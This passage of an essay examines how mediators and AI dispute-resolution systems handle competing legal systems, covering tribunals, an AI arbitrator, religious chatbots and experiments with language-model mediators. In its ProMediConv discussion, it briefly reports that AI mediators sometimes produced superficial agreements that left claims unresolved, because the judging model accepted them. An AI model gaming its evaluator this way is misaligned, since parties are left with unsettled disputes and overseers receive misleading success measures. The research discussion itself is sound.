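Sometimes both parties want to use the same law and only the mediator has doubts. Another invented case in *Mediating Multiculturally* concerns Ziba, 17, and her husband Ahmed, 44, who want to divorce under Islamic law as their imam has explained it. Ahmed will consent only if Ziba gives up $40,000 she is owed under their marriage contract. He also insists that she hand over each of their sons at the age of five, two years earlier than the imam's rule requires, and she tearfully agrees to both conditions.

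The chapter's two commentators reach opposite conclusions. Menkel-Meadow would tell the couple, in a joint meeting, that American law would probably give Ziba financial support and custody. If they still insisted on Islamic law, she would withdraw. She says openly that she is not impartial. She also doubts that Ziba could have consented to the marriage at 13.

Abramson would continue mediating because Ziba's alternatives seem worse to him and he might help her get "the least bad" outcome. He would still make sure she knew about a New York law that lets a court, when dividing the couple's property, consider a husband's use of a religious barrier to remarriage. He would withdraw if the practice violated an internationally recognised norm or if he could no longer be impartial.

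Both commentators would therefore tell Ziba about state law, although neither she nor Ahmed had asked about it. They disagree about what to do if she chooses Islamic law anyway. Abramson's appeal to international norms still requires choosing between systems, because those norms come from treaties between states, and a religious party may ask why they should prevail.

In the inheritance dispute, the daughter is most likely to lack such information. She may not know that the statute would give her more than her brother's rules. A mediator who explains this to her should be equally ready to tell the widow that the Sunni rules protect her if the state does not recognise her marriage.

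Menkel-Meadow adds that parties often have to negotiate which norms will govern before they can negotiate anything else. If they cannot agree on that, she thinks mediation may be the wrong process. She accepts that people sometimes agree on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it, but warns that such an agreement may be hard to enforce or to justify to outsiders. The widow and the son can partly meet this concern by dividing the savings in a way that each can justify under their own law.

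### Can any mediator be neutral between systems?

A sceptic could argue that no mediator can be neutral between normative systems, however careful she is:

1. A mediator has to choose which rules to describe, in what order and in what words.
2. Those choices affect what the parties expect and therefore what they will accept.
3. Saying nothing is also a choice, because it leaves people with whatever they already believed.
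4. No standard independent of all the systems shows which choice is neutral.
5. So every mediator favours some system.

The arithmetic above supports the claim that a mediator's choices affect the bargaining, but a mediator can affect the result without favouring a legal system. Political philosophers who discuss whether a state can be neutral between ways of life distinguish a policy's effects from the reasons for it, and the same distinction applies to mediators. Suppose the mediator truthfully tells the son that the courts would apply the statute. She has reported a fact without taking a side if she would have told the widow just as plainly that the courts would apply the Sunni rules, had they been the ones that applied. Developers can test an AI mediator for this by rerunning the dispute with the two laws exchanged.

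A mediator's silence can help one side. If the son wrongly believes that the courts apply Islamic law, a mediator who says nothing leaves him bargaining on that belief, which may cost his mother thousands. One remedy is to let the parties decide at the start what they want explained, so that the mediator does not make that choice alone. That does not work if the son prefers that nobody explain the statute. The mediator then has to choose, and informing everyone is easier to defend, because people who know about a law can still decide not to use it.

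The lack of an independent standard is the most serious difficulty. Letting the parties decide assumes that people may settle their affairs by agreement. The brother denies this about the plot, since he believes nobody in the conversation has the power to give it away. If the mediator treats his consent as enough, the process contradicts his law. She can reduce the problem by leaving the plot out of the discussion until the elders take part, but she cannot remove it, because mediation depends on agreement and his law does not allow agreement to settle what happens to the land. She should tell him this before he takes part.

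Even if all the premises are true, they show only that no mediator is completely neutral, and some mediators can still be less partial than others. One who explains all three laws with equal care, and asks people who know each of them to correct her, favours the statute less than one who explains only the statute. Menkel-Meadow thinks mediators should disclose the bias that remains, and must tell the parties about any legal, cultural or religious commitments that will affect their work. A human mediator can identify her commitments by thinking about her own views, but the developers of an AI system would have to test it to find its biases.

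Ahmed, Imam and Iftikhar (2025) argue in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Cross-Cultural Mediation* that AI could make mediation more neutral by detecting a mediator's unconscious bias, analysing tone and suggesting proposals that suit each party's culture without taking sides. They base this on a review of literature and legal documents, not on an experiment. They also hope that the parties can put their cultural differences behind them. That might help two companies that have misread each other's manners, but the son regards his inheritance law as an obligation, so a mediator who asked him to put it aside would be asking him to give up his claim.

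### Known elders and neutral strangers

Many communities would not choose a stranger to settle a dispute. Allport notes in *Mediation* that one can trace mediation's origins to communities, where shared social norms have a distinct role, and that civil courts have since partly absorbed it. In such a community, people may trust an elder because he knows the families, remembers earlier promises and will have to live with them afterwards. They choose him because he knows and believes in their normative system, and they don't expect him to be neutral between it and others.

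*Legal Pluralism in Business Dispute Resolution* (Ariyani, Mahfiana and colleagues, 2026) examines how small businesses in Jambi, Indonesia, use customary law. The researchers interviewed 22 people, including customary leaders, business owners and others who had been involved in disputes. They found that customary settlement helped preserve trust and social harmony, which they credit to shared values and the standing of the customary authorities. They also conclude that it often worked better than formal procedures. The sample is weak support for that comparison, because the researchers chose people with experience of customary settlement and found more through their recommendations. People whom the elders had treated badly might be missing. A business dispute is also easier than the widow's in one respect, since both traders may want to keep doing business, while she may want to take her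 money and leave.

An elder's closeness to a dispute can harm someone who questions the community's rules. When Hannah, in the Brooklyn case, asked her neighbourhood rabbi for help with her husband's gambling, he told her to pray and keep being a good wife. The brother's elders also have a stake in the outcome, because their lineage would keep the plot if they ruled for him. They are the best source on what the custom requires, but the widow has good reason not to want them as the only judges.

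A community can also balance one side's representative against the other's instead of looking for a neutral person, as the Philippine councils do when spouses divorce. The family could do something similar by letting the widow and the brother each bring someone they trust to the discussion of the plot. An AI mediator could record what each adviser said and point out where they disagreed. The AI has no standing in the lineage and will not have to live beside the family afterwards, so it should not present itself as a substitute for the elder.

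## Whose rules are built into the systems now in use

Legal commitments enter mediation software through its designers' choices, often in places the parties never see. The four main places are the form on which a person describes the dispute, the texts from which the system draws its answers, the settlements it offers, and the final check before a result takes effect.

Any of the four could exclude the brother in the example. An intake form might have a field for his relationship to the dead man but none for the lineage. A search tool might cover only statutes. A menu of settlements might list only selling the plot or dividing it, and a reviewer might strike out any clause that a state court would not enforce. The people who made these choices might have considered them purely technical.

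### Commercial platforms

Online marketplaces write most of the rules for their own dispute systems, within the limits of state law. A buyer whose camera never arrived typically picks a complaint from one list and a remedy, such as a refund, from another. This works well because both sides accepted the marketplace's terms when they signed up, and buyers and sellers rarely disagree about whose law applies to a missing delivery.

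It works less well if someone does have another law in mind. Suppose a seller is late with a refund and the marketplace adds interest, which he believes Islam forbids him to pay. He can explain this in a comment box, but if the list of objections has no entry for it, the software will probably record an unpaid debt.

Other businesses hire a specialist company to run the process. *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India* (Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam, 2025) describes one such company, Sama, which mediates about 2,000 cases a week for e-commerce and insurance platforms. When a business is a party to the disputes it sends to such a company, it has chosen the forum before the other side knows there is a dispute.

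### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is Canada's first online tribunal. It decides claims of up to $5,000 and several other kinds of case, including disputes over vehicle accidents and jointly owned buildings. It does not decide inheritance disputes, so the family could not use it. But unlike most online systems, it has published a statement on legal pluralism.

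Most claims pass through four stages. The parties negotiate, a case manager helps them try to settle, staff collect their evidence and arguments, and a tribunal member makes a decision with the force of a court order. People encounter state law before any of these stages. Clicklaw's *Solution Explorer* describes the first step as an online tool that combines legal information with the application form. According to Courthouse Libraries BC, each type of claim has its own version, which takes the user through a series of questions. People therefore have to fit a problem into one of the tribunal's categories before anyone else reads about it.

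The Civil Resolution Tribunal counted 334,702 sessions with this tool between July 2016 and March 2026, but only 59,740 applications. Some people used the tool more than once, and others may have learned that they had no claim or settled the dispute themselves. People who used the tool but never applied had seen only its account of the law.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2026 Reconciliation Plan* (2026) acknowledges that British Columbia has more than one legal system. It says that the tribunal applies the province's legislation and the common law, and that Indigenous law may form part of the analysis "where legislation or the courts provide for it". Griffiths would have called this weak pluralism, because the state decides when Indigenous law counts.

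The plan leaves that question to the member who decides the case. But members had made final decisions in only 11,957, or about 24%, of the 50,332 disputes that the tribunal had closed by March 2026. The parties withdrew or settled 22,687, and another 11,357 ended in default decisions. If a party raises Indigenous law during negotiation, no one there can rule on it. The parties can still agree on terms that reflect their own law, but they do so without knowing whether a member would have applied it.

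The tribunal has done more to adapt its procedure. Since 2020 its Navigators, staff who explain the process to Indigenous participants, have helped 354 people. In 2023 a council of lawyers and educators from several Indigenous communities, including the Nisga'a, reviewed the website and procedures. The tribunal later acted on some of the council's recommendations. It also offers telephone interpretation in more than 20 Indigenous languages.

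The tribunal decides most cases on written documents, but a new rule lists Indigenous identity as a factor when someone asks for an oral hearing. This could affect which law the tribunal hears about, because an elder who teaches law through stories could explain it much better aloud than on a form.

The legislation also leaves some room. The tribunal's founding bill, published by the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, directed the tribunal to apply "principles of law and fairness" and to recognise relationships that would continue after the dispute. A later amending bill from the same legislature allowed it to refuse a claim better suited to another legally binding process. A First Nation's own tribunal might qualify, but that depends on the old question of whose recognition makes a process legally binding.

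Daily Hive's *Indigenous B.C. land rights come into question in legal fight* (2026) reports a case in which a party did invoke Indigenous authority. A tenant and her partner wanted $2,000 in deposits back from their landlords. The landlords argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the home was on the reserve of the Cowichan Tribes, a First Nation. The tribunal member disagreed, finding that the tenant could rely on the common law of contract because the province's tenancy office had already declined the case and the Cowichan Tribes had no law that applied. The landlords had to pay $3,350.87, including a $1,000 penalty set by the contract.

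The finding about Cowichan law is the difficult part of the decision. A people may have no written rule on rental deposits and still have principles about returning what one holds for somebody else. Borrows's warning against inferring a lack of law from a lack of institutions applies here. But someone has to present evidence of those principles, and nobody is likely to pay for a two-day meeting of experts, like the one in *Ellis*, in a $2,000 dispute.

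The member enforced the contract's terms without relying on any provincial statute, so people who want this tribunal to apply their own norms may do better to write them into an agreement than to argue about jurisdiction afterwards.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association gives software a larger part in the decision. Its AI arbitrator launched in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, and is now also available for commercial cases, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. The name is misleading because a human arbitrator issues every award.

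The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to agree to the procedure and the claimant to pay $2,500. Each side submits its arguments, its evidence and any legal authority it relies on. The software summarises these and the parties comment on the summaries. The software then drafts an award, which the human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite.

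This procedure is more open to other laws than a menu is, because the parties supply the legal authority themselves. A trader who thinks Islamic law governs a partnership can submit the rulings that support him. The software and the human arbitrator may consider only the submissions, so a party who leaves out his law cannot count on either to look it up.

The Rules have no provision for choosing between two laws if the other trader cites a state statute. They have only a general clause that lets the association or the human arbitrator decide how to proceed when the Rules don't cover an issue. In most commercial cases the contract will name the governing law, and the arbitrator can follow it. If it names none, one person may have to decide which law applies, the question that most divides the parties, under a clause written for procedural gaps.

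The parties can check the software's summaries of their claims and of the key issues, but they do not see its analysis of those issues or the draft award. Suppose the summary correctly states that the trader relies on an Islamic rule about sharing losses, but the draft treats the rule as evidence of what the partners intended instead of as law. He could approve the summary and never learn how the mistake arose unless the final award revealed it.

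The human arbitrator is supposed to catch such mistakes, and the software chooses the arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object to the choice, for example because of bias, but the software also chooses the replacement. People who use religious arbitration often care a great deal about appointing someone learned in their law, and these Rules give them no way to do so.

Training is a less visible source of rules. The American Arbitration Association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). Gorer argues in *AI Arbitration* (2026) that past awards can carry into new drafts their assumptions about liability, damages and how to read contracts. If most of the construction awards applied American contract law, as seems likely, the training data covers one side's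 authorities in the traders' dispute far more than the other's.

Gorer also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. The risk is greater when the reviewer doesn't know the relevant law. An arbitrator with no training in Islamic law, for example, can notice a missing invoice more easily than a misread ruling. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how to detect such reliance when there are no obvious errors.

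The association reports that the system saves 20–25% of the time and 35–45% of the cost in suitable cases. The family's case would not be suitable, because it involves four people and is neither commercial nor about construction.

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's own submissions. The decision is not binding, but it could shift the user's estimate of p in the bargaining model above. If the trader submitted only Islamic authorities, he would get an estimate that did not account for the other side's law. The association warns readers in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* not to confuse the two tools.

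### A trial of chatbots in India's Lok Adalats

India's Lok Adalats are settlement forums that the state introduced in 1982 on the model of village dispute resolution. They now handle millions of traffic fines. In one session in March 2022, Sama and Maharashtra's state legal services authority managed more than 5.3 million.

Chandra and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could help people with these cases. They built it from recordings of 400 earlier helpline calls, which they transcribed and sorted by theme, and from Sama's own list of common questions. Everyone in the trial received a text message with a link to Sama's website. The researchers then randomly assigned the cases to five kinds of help:

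- a human agent on WhatsApp, which was Sama's usual service and the comparison group
- the chatbot alone
- a telephone line with recorded answers
- the telephone line, with a human agent for anyone still dissatisfied
- the chatbot, with a human agent for anyone still dissatisfied

Across 11,694 observations, people with the chatbot alone viewed about 0.11 more pages per case than those with the human agent. The increase was about 0.15 for both the chatbot with an agent and the telephone line with an agent, so the effect was not unique to chatbots. There was no clear difference in clicks and other actions.

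The researchers conclude that chatbots increased engagement without slowing the resolution of cases. The claim about speed is doubtful. They describe their measure of duration as the speed of resolution, but the notes to their results define it as the time users spent on the site. By that measure, people with the chatbot and an agent took significantly longer than the comparison group. Users who spent longer on the site or viewed extra pages may have been more interested or more confused. The trial did not measure whether users thought the outcome was fair, so it only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that users were better able to express themselves.

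State traffic law sets the fine in these cases, and the state collects it. The chatbot recognises a user's question and responds with prepared prompts and instructions. A driver who said that the village elders had already dealt with the matter would get a useful reply only if earlier callers had raised the point or Sama had anticipated it. In three of the five groups, he could raise it with a human agent. A forum modelled on the village can therefore leave very little room for what the village decides, as Merry found in Papua New Guinea.

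This does little harm in traffic cases, where few drivers think another law sets the speed limit. But Chandra and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other parts of the Indian justice system. In most of India, inheritance depends on the dead person's religion or tribe, so a chatbot for inheritance disputes would have to determine which law applied before it could answer anything else. The trial did not test any question of that kind.

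### A simulator that scores mediators on statutes

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system that simulates a whole mediation with language models in every role. The researchers built it from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The court had withheld the original discussions to protect privacy, so the models generate the dialogue.

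The simulated mediator receives a summary of the dispute, each party's position and the established facts. It then writes a proposal that must contain the points in dispute, the legal bases and a solution. The parties bargain over the proposal for up to five rounds, then the mediator writes a final version.

"Legal bases" here means provisions of statutes. Human experts had identified an average of 3.4 for each dispute, and Chen and colleagues measured what share of them the AI mediator cited. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, cited 30% unaided and 36% when a search tool gave it ten provisions to choose from. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 6% to 19% with the tool. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

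This system's search tool and its score both rely on state law. A mediator would get no credit for asking the brother good questions or describing the lineage's rules correctly, though it would lose no points either, because the score ignores extra citations. But a developer who used the score to improve a mediator would be training it to look only for statutes.

Chen and colleagues gave the simulated parties styles of behaviour from a standard questionnaire on conflict, but none of these styles represents a person who thinks he has no right to compromise. All parties accepted the result in 82% of cases when the researchers assigned no style, in 99% when everyone was told to compromise and in 11% when everyone was told to compete. The competing style means "prioritizing self-interest and often dominating others". A son who refused to bargain over a Qur'anic share would look like a competitor,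 although he might refuse just as firmly if the verse gave him less.

The results for accommodating parties, who put other people's interests first, are relevant to the daughter. When everyone was accommodating, the model that judged the transcripts scored their consensus at 75.5 out of 100, compared with 71.0 when nobody had an assigned style. Satisfaction was slightly lower, at 53.4 compared with 54.8. The scores come from models, not people, but they illustrate how a mediator that aims for visible agreement could score well on agreement while someone gives way and gains nothing.

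Chen and colleagues also asked legal experts to compare 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed. The evaluators rated 19 of the 20 comparisons a tie on the legality of the final solution. All the evaluators had passed China's national legal examination, so they presumably took "legality" to mean compliance with Chinese state law. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human version in five cases and the simulation in two.

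Chen and colleagues believe the system could work across legal systems and cultures, because it takes its stages and styles from general theories of negotiation. Its scoring would have to change first. Researchers could list the rules in each party's law, have people qualified in that law check the list, and score the mediator separately on each list. The results would then show the bias of a mediator that found 90% of the statutes but 10% of the lineage's rules.

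### Religious chatbots

Religious chatbots start from a religious source instead of a statute. In his survey of Islamic chatbots, Ahmad classifies them by who governs them, the range of subjects they cover, whether they offer education or something closer to a ruling, how they produce answers, and which branch of Islam they follow.

Dubai's Virtual Ifta has the clearest line of authority. The emirate's Islamic affairs department launched it to answer a fixed set of common questions by chat. The department controls what the system covers, which reduces the risk of an invented ruling, and users know who is responsible for a bad answer. However, the set may not include the son's question about an eighth share that a state court will not enforce.

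WisQu serves Shia Muslims and draws on the Qur'an, reports of the Prophet's words and deeds (hadith), and Shia jurisprudence. For the family's savings, this choice of tradition makes no difference, because the main Shia school also gives the widow 30,000 and the son twice the daughter's share. It would matter a great deal if the dead man had left no son:

| Share if there were no son | Sunni rules | Main Shia school |
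|---|---|---|
| Widow | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Daughter | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| Brother | 90,000 | 0 |

Under Shia law, a child of either sex excludes the dead man's brother from inheriting. Ahmad finds that most of the other chatbots follow Sunni thought, so a Shia daughter who asked one without mentioning her tradition could give up 90,000 that her own law assigns to her.

Ansari Chat is more open. Its developers have published the code for both its interface and its back end. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts, here the Qur'an and hadith, and a language model then writes an answer from the passages found. Ahmad notes that it can present several scholarly views. A critic can learn from the code how the search works, but not why the language model stressed one passage over another.

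Many competitors disclose far less. Ahmad lists no source information for IslamicGPT, and SheikhGPT discloses little while offering rulings in the persona of a scholar. Ahmad recommends that every answer cite its sources and name the school it follows, and that boards of jurists review the systems and correct errors. In Islamic ethics, a scholar who issues a ruling is accountable for it to the community and to God. When a chatbot produces something that reads like a ruling, responsibility for it is spread so widely among developers, data suppliers and institutions that perhaps none of them will accept it.

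A chatbot that openly follows one school can be useful in a mediation that involves several bodies of law. If the son brings an answer from WisQu, his mother knows which tradition it represents and can ask a scholar of that tradition to check it. But none of Ahmad's five categories covers what a chatbot does when the user is also subject to a state statute or a custom. A chatbot can state Islamic law perfectly and still leave the son unaware that a court will award his mother 80,000.

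Saudi Arabia's "fatwa robots", which guide pilgrims in the Grand Mosque complex in Mecca, can connect a user to a human scholar by video. A mediator for the family could similarly call the brother's elders by video when someone asks what the custom forbids.

### Where a party can bring in another law

| System | Whose rules it applies | Where they enter | What a party can do with another law |
|---|---|---|---|
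| Online marketplace | The company's, within state law | Lists of complaints and remedies | Mention it in a comment |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | The province's legislation and the common law | First questions and final decision | Ask a member to consider it where state law allows |
| AI arbitrator | Those the parties submit | Submissions, training and human review | Submit it and correct the summary |
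| Lok Adalat chatbot | State traffic law | Prepared questions and answers | Raise it with a human agent, if there is one |
| AgentMediation | Chinese statutes | Search tool and scoring | Argue from it, though the score ignores it |
| Virtual Ifta | Islamic law, as Dubai's authorities state it | A fixed set of questions | Very little, unless the set covers it |
| WisQu | Shia law | Source texts | Ask, but the sources are all Islamic |
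| Ansari Chat | Islamic law, with several scholarly views | Retrieved texts | Ask, but the sources are all Islamic |

Rules built into the first question are the hardest to challenge, because they determine what people can say. If the form never let the brother mention a custom, a human reviewer at the end cannot consider it. The AI arbitrator avoids this problem, but its later reasoning is hard to inspect. The tribunal has the problem because it starts with fixed categories, but a human makes the final decision.

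A system for disputes like the family's could combine the better features of each. It could first ask every party which rules they think should decide the matter and who could explain them. It could then show each party its summary of their law, as the AI arbitrator does, and let them correct it before the others rely on it. It could adapt the tribunal's rule on oral hearings to hear from people whose law is not written down. The final check would need a competent reviewer for each of the three laws, which would cost more than using a single reviewer and might be too expensive for a small estate.

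For now, the family would have trouble finding a specialised service that would take its whole dispute. A general chatbot would accept it at once, but its only intake may be what the first family member to use it says in their own words.

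## How well AI mediates: the experiments

A general chatbot would agree to mediate the family's dispute, but it might not do it well. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models can write statements that a group will endorse, calm angry people, find trades that help both sides and choose the right moment to speak. The tests used disputes over refunds, web addresses and charity budgets, as well as invented quarrels. None is much like the family's dispute, so how the researchers defined success matters as much as the scores.

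### The Habermas Machine

The best-known early system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which its designers described in *Science* in 2024. It looks for common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain the procedure in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members then criticise the one they like best, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

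In the 2024 experiments, participants in Britain endorsed the system's statements more than those of people acting as mediators, and groups ended up less divided than they began. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. The 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues discusses, without reporting a new experiment, what such a system would need before governments relied on it, such as a way for participants to correct the model's predictions about them.

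Everyone can support a statement that doesn't resolve the dispute. The whole family might endorse "We want to honour his memory and look after his widow" and still disagree about every share. The voting step causes a different problem. If the widow, the son and the daughter all ranked a statement in favour of selling the plot above one in favour of keeping it, the brother would lose three to one under the usual rules for counting ranked votes. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could change the count to give minorities more weight, but that would not address the brother's objection that these four people cannot vote on the plot at all.

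### Calming people and finding trades

The Habermas Machine's users disagreed about policy, but none had wronged another. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied an angrier dispute. They asked 164 Americans to play an online seller who has refused a refund for a basketball jersey. The buyer, always played by the language model GPT-4o, wanted the jersey for a sick nephew, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. The buyer and seller could bargain over the refund, the reviews and apologies.

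Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were novices recruited online. After each message in the AI version, a small model rated the need to intervene, and GPT-5 wrote to the parties when the rating was high enough.

The AI calmed sellers more than the novice human mediators did. On average, the share of negative emotion in a seller's messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not change significantly around the human mediators' messages. But another language model measured the emotions, and its ratings matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but not for fear (0.03). The measure of negative emotion included both.

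Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. If mediation made no difference, gaps at least this large would turn up about half the time.

Hale and Gratch also looked for joint gains, which are possible when the two sides care about different things. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance, and the researchers compared these weights with the buyer's fixed priorities. Their measure of the potential for trade is 0 if the priorities match exactly and 1 if they do not overlap. A seller with average priorities would score only about 0.08, because sellers and the buyer both cared most about the refund. A seller who cared only about getting the buyer's review removed would score almost 0.8, and could give the refund in exchange for the removal.

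The AI's advantage over the novices in joint points grew with this potential, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the novices, which may explain any advantage it had. Both the AI and the novices could see how the parties had allocated their points, which a real mediator would have to find out.

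Trades of this kind would not help the family much with the savings, because any money the widow gains comes from one of her children. They might help with the plot, if she mainly wants a home and the brother mainly wants the land to stay whole. But a points system assumes that each party would give up anything in exchange for enough of something else. Even if the brother put all 100 points on keeping the plot, the software would still treat a sale as a loss he might accept, while his position is that he has no power to agree to a sale.

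### Improving a deal after it is made

Another experiment had real people on both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) paired 344 Americans to negotiate the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, any deal was final. In the other half, once the buyer and seller had a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed them separately and proposed a replacement that took effect only if both accepted it.

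Pairs adopted the replacement 87% of the time. They also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs without the AI did. The AI rarely changed the price and usually added terms the pair had not thought of.

The timing helps explain why people might confide in the AI. A buyer who needs the address by next week will hide that during the bargaining, because the seller could charge more. Once the price is fixed, she can safely say so, because both sides can fall back on the first deal, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

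Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance by both sides as evidence that the new deal harmed neither. That is reasonable when the dispute is over a web address, which nobody else has a claim to. But a revised deal between the widow and the son could please them both at the expense of the daughter, or of cousins who farm the lineage's land. The experiment also had no human intermediary, so it can't show that the AI did better than a competent person would have.

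The method might still work for the savings. If the widow and the son had already agreed on a division that both their laws allow, a private interview could reveal that she would accept less money in exchange for help with rent. But the interview would not produce that first agreement, which is the hard part for them.

The evidence for private preparation before bargaining is weaker so far. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes two studies of a conflict between roommates, with 38 and 22 people. Participants rated their own readiness immediately afterwards, and neither study followed them into an actual negotiation.

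### Liking the mediator

People can prefer an AI-led discussion that does not bring them closer together. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes. One study compared three models as facilitators, and a larger one compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitation.

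The AI did not significantly increase agreement within groups, but participants preferred having it. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The AI also changed some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points.

That figure is the largest shift in an exploratory analysis, and it came from quick decisions about other people's money. Still, 5.5% of the family's savings is 13,200, more than the 10,000 difference between the daughter's share under the statute and her share under the Sunni rules. A mediator could shift that much without anyone complaining, so asking the family whether the process felt fair would not be enough of a check. Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes, the conduct of the discussion and participants' opinions separately.

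### Simulated disputes

Experiments with people are expensive, so the largest tests use language models as disputants too. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search the web for real public disputes in eight areas, including healthcare, the environment and business. Another model rewrote the disputes with fictional names. The researchers kept 40 that simulated parties had failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator.

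They then ran each dispute under 15 conditions. Some made the parties more competitive or more emotional, and others added a third party, a longer history or a cultural identity. Eight models each mediated all 600 combinations.

A further model scored agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged. The main result is the share of the remaining gap that the mediator closed:

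consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) ÷ (1 − score without)

For example, if the parties reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap on average, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, closed 15.7%. The eight models together averaged 41.3% in disputes over transactions but only 16.6% in disputes within organisations. The eight areas did not include family disputes.

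The average includes many deliberately difficult conditions. In repeated runs of the disputes without those conditions, the larger Qwen3-235B closed about 56% of the gap. Scores dropped most when the parties were all competitive or all accommodating, which suggests that mediators have trouble both with people who refuse to give way and with people who give way too easily.

The scoring was fairly reliable for what it measured. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with the ratings of two graduate students supervised by a researcher trained in negotiation. When Yun and colleagues replaced the model that played the parties, the scores changed, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses mostly stayed the same.

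The best score does not show the limit of what AI can do, because both proprietary mediators were small, cheap versions and the researchers did not test the full GPT-5.4 as a mediator. Developers have released much stronger models since. The models used by Hale and Gratch (GPT-5) and by Yang and Nyarko (GPT-4.1) are also out of date.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used cases closer to the family's situation. It drew on 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation, of which 18% concerned family and marriage and 16% estates and land. A language model reconstructed the dialogues around the recorded facts and the relevant law. The researchers then tested AI mediators on some of the cases, again with simulated parties.

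Their own trained mediator resolved 91% of its test cases, but they noticed that mediators sometimes reached a superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims, because the model that judged the outcome would accept it. In the family's case, a mediator could do this by announcing a deal on the savings and never returning to the plot.

Wei and colleagues also tracked how each party's attitude changed during the conversation, to detect shortcuts. This measure correlated at 0.74 with experienced human mediators' judgments of whether the mediation had succeeded. It suits disputes in which the parties' attitudes are the obstacle. If a brother stays courteous throughout but never consents to a sale, the mediation might still look like a failure.

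One technique in the Chinese material is strategic ambiguity, such as telling a young husband that there is no need to settle who was right. This would work for the savings, since the widow and the son can agree on sums while disagreeing about whose law determines them. But it would be dangerous for the plot of land, because a buyer will want to know whether the dead man owned it, and a settlement that is vague about ownership only postpones the argument.

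In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on heated Reddit threads about six subjects, including religion. AI judges scored the models' analysis of each quarrel and their attempts to calm it. Average scores ranged from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, and religion was among the lower-scoring subjects.

The researchers also simulated how users would reply. They report that after mediation the replies contained less toxic language and fewer exclamation marks, but there was little change in how argumentative they were. This may be a better result than it sounds, because the son could stop insulting his uncle without conceding anything about the law of inheritance, and a mediator should not count his remaining disagreement as hostility.

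The models' messages were longer and harder to read than those of human mediators, and they contained fewer questions. Asking fewer questions would matter in the family's case, because the lineage's rules may exist only in people's memories, and someone would have to ask about them.

### Culture and timing

Two of these projects tested cultural differences, which people can easily mistake for differences in law. Yun and colleagues gave simulated parties American, Chinese or Korean identities through descriptions based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures from 0 to 100 on six scales, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. All the parties still spoke English.

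The mediators did worse as the parties' scores moved away from American norms. This effect was consistent, but smaller than the effect of any other change to the parties or the dispute. It is a reason to test AI mediators outside the United States, but we can learn little from it about legal pluralism. The widow, the son and the brother might have identical scores on all six scales and still rely on three different laws, while two Muslims from countries with very different scores would both say that a widow with children inherits an eighth.

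In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,661 dialogues between people from different countries whose values clash. In one, a Cypriot and a Singaporean disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The researchers tested six models on 158 of the dialogues by asking at which turn a mediator should step in. The correct answer was always one of six turns, so guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

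The models chose the right turn in 11% to 36% of cases and usually chose one that was too early. Five of the six models did worse when asked to reason step by step. Further training on the other dialogues raised the accuracy of three of the smaller models to between 92% and 98%.

These results come from old models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The correct turn is also somewhat artificial, because it is where the researchers' software prompted the characters to start disagreeing. A good mediator might let people argue for a while before saying anything. The high scores after training could partly reflect how predictable the generated dialogues were.

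### Success as seeing others' values as equally valid

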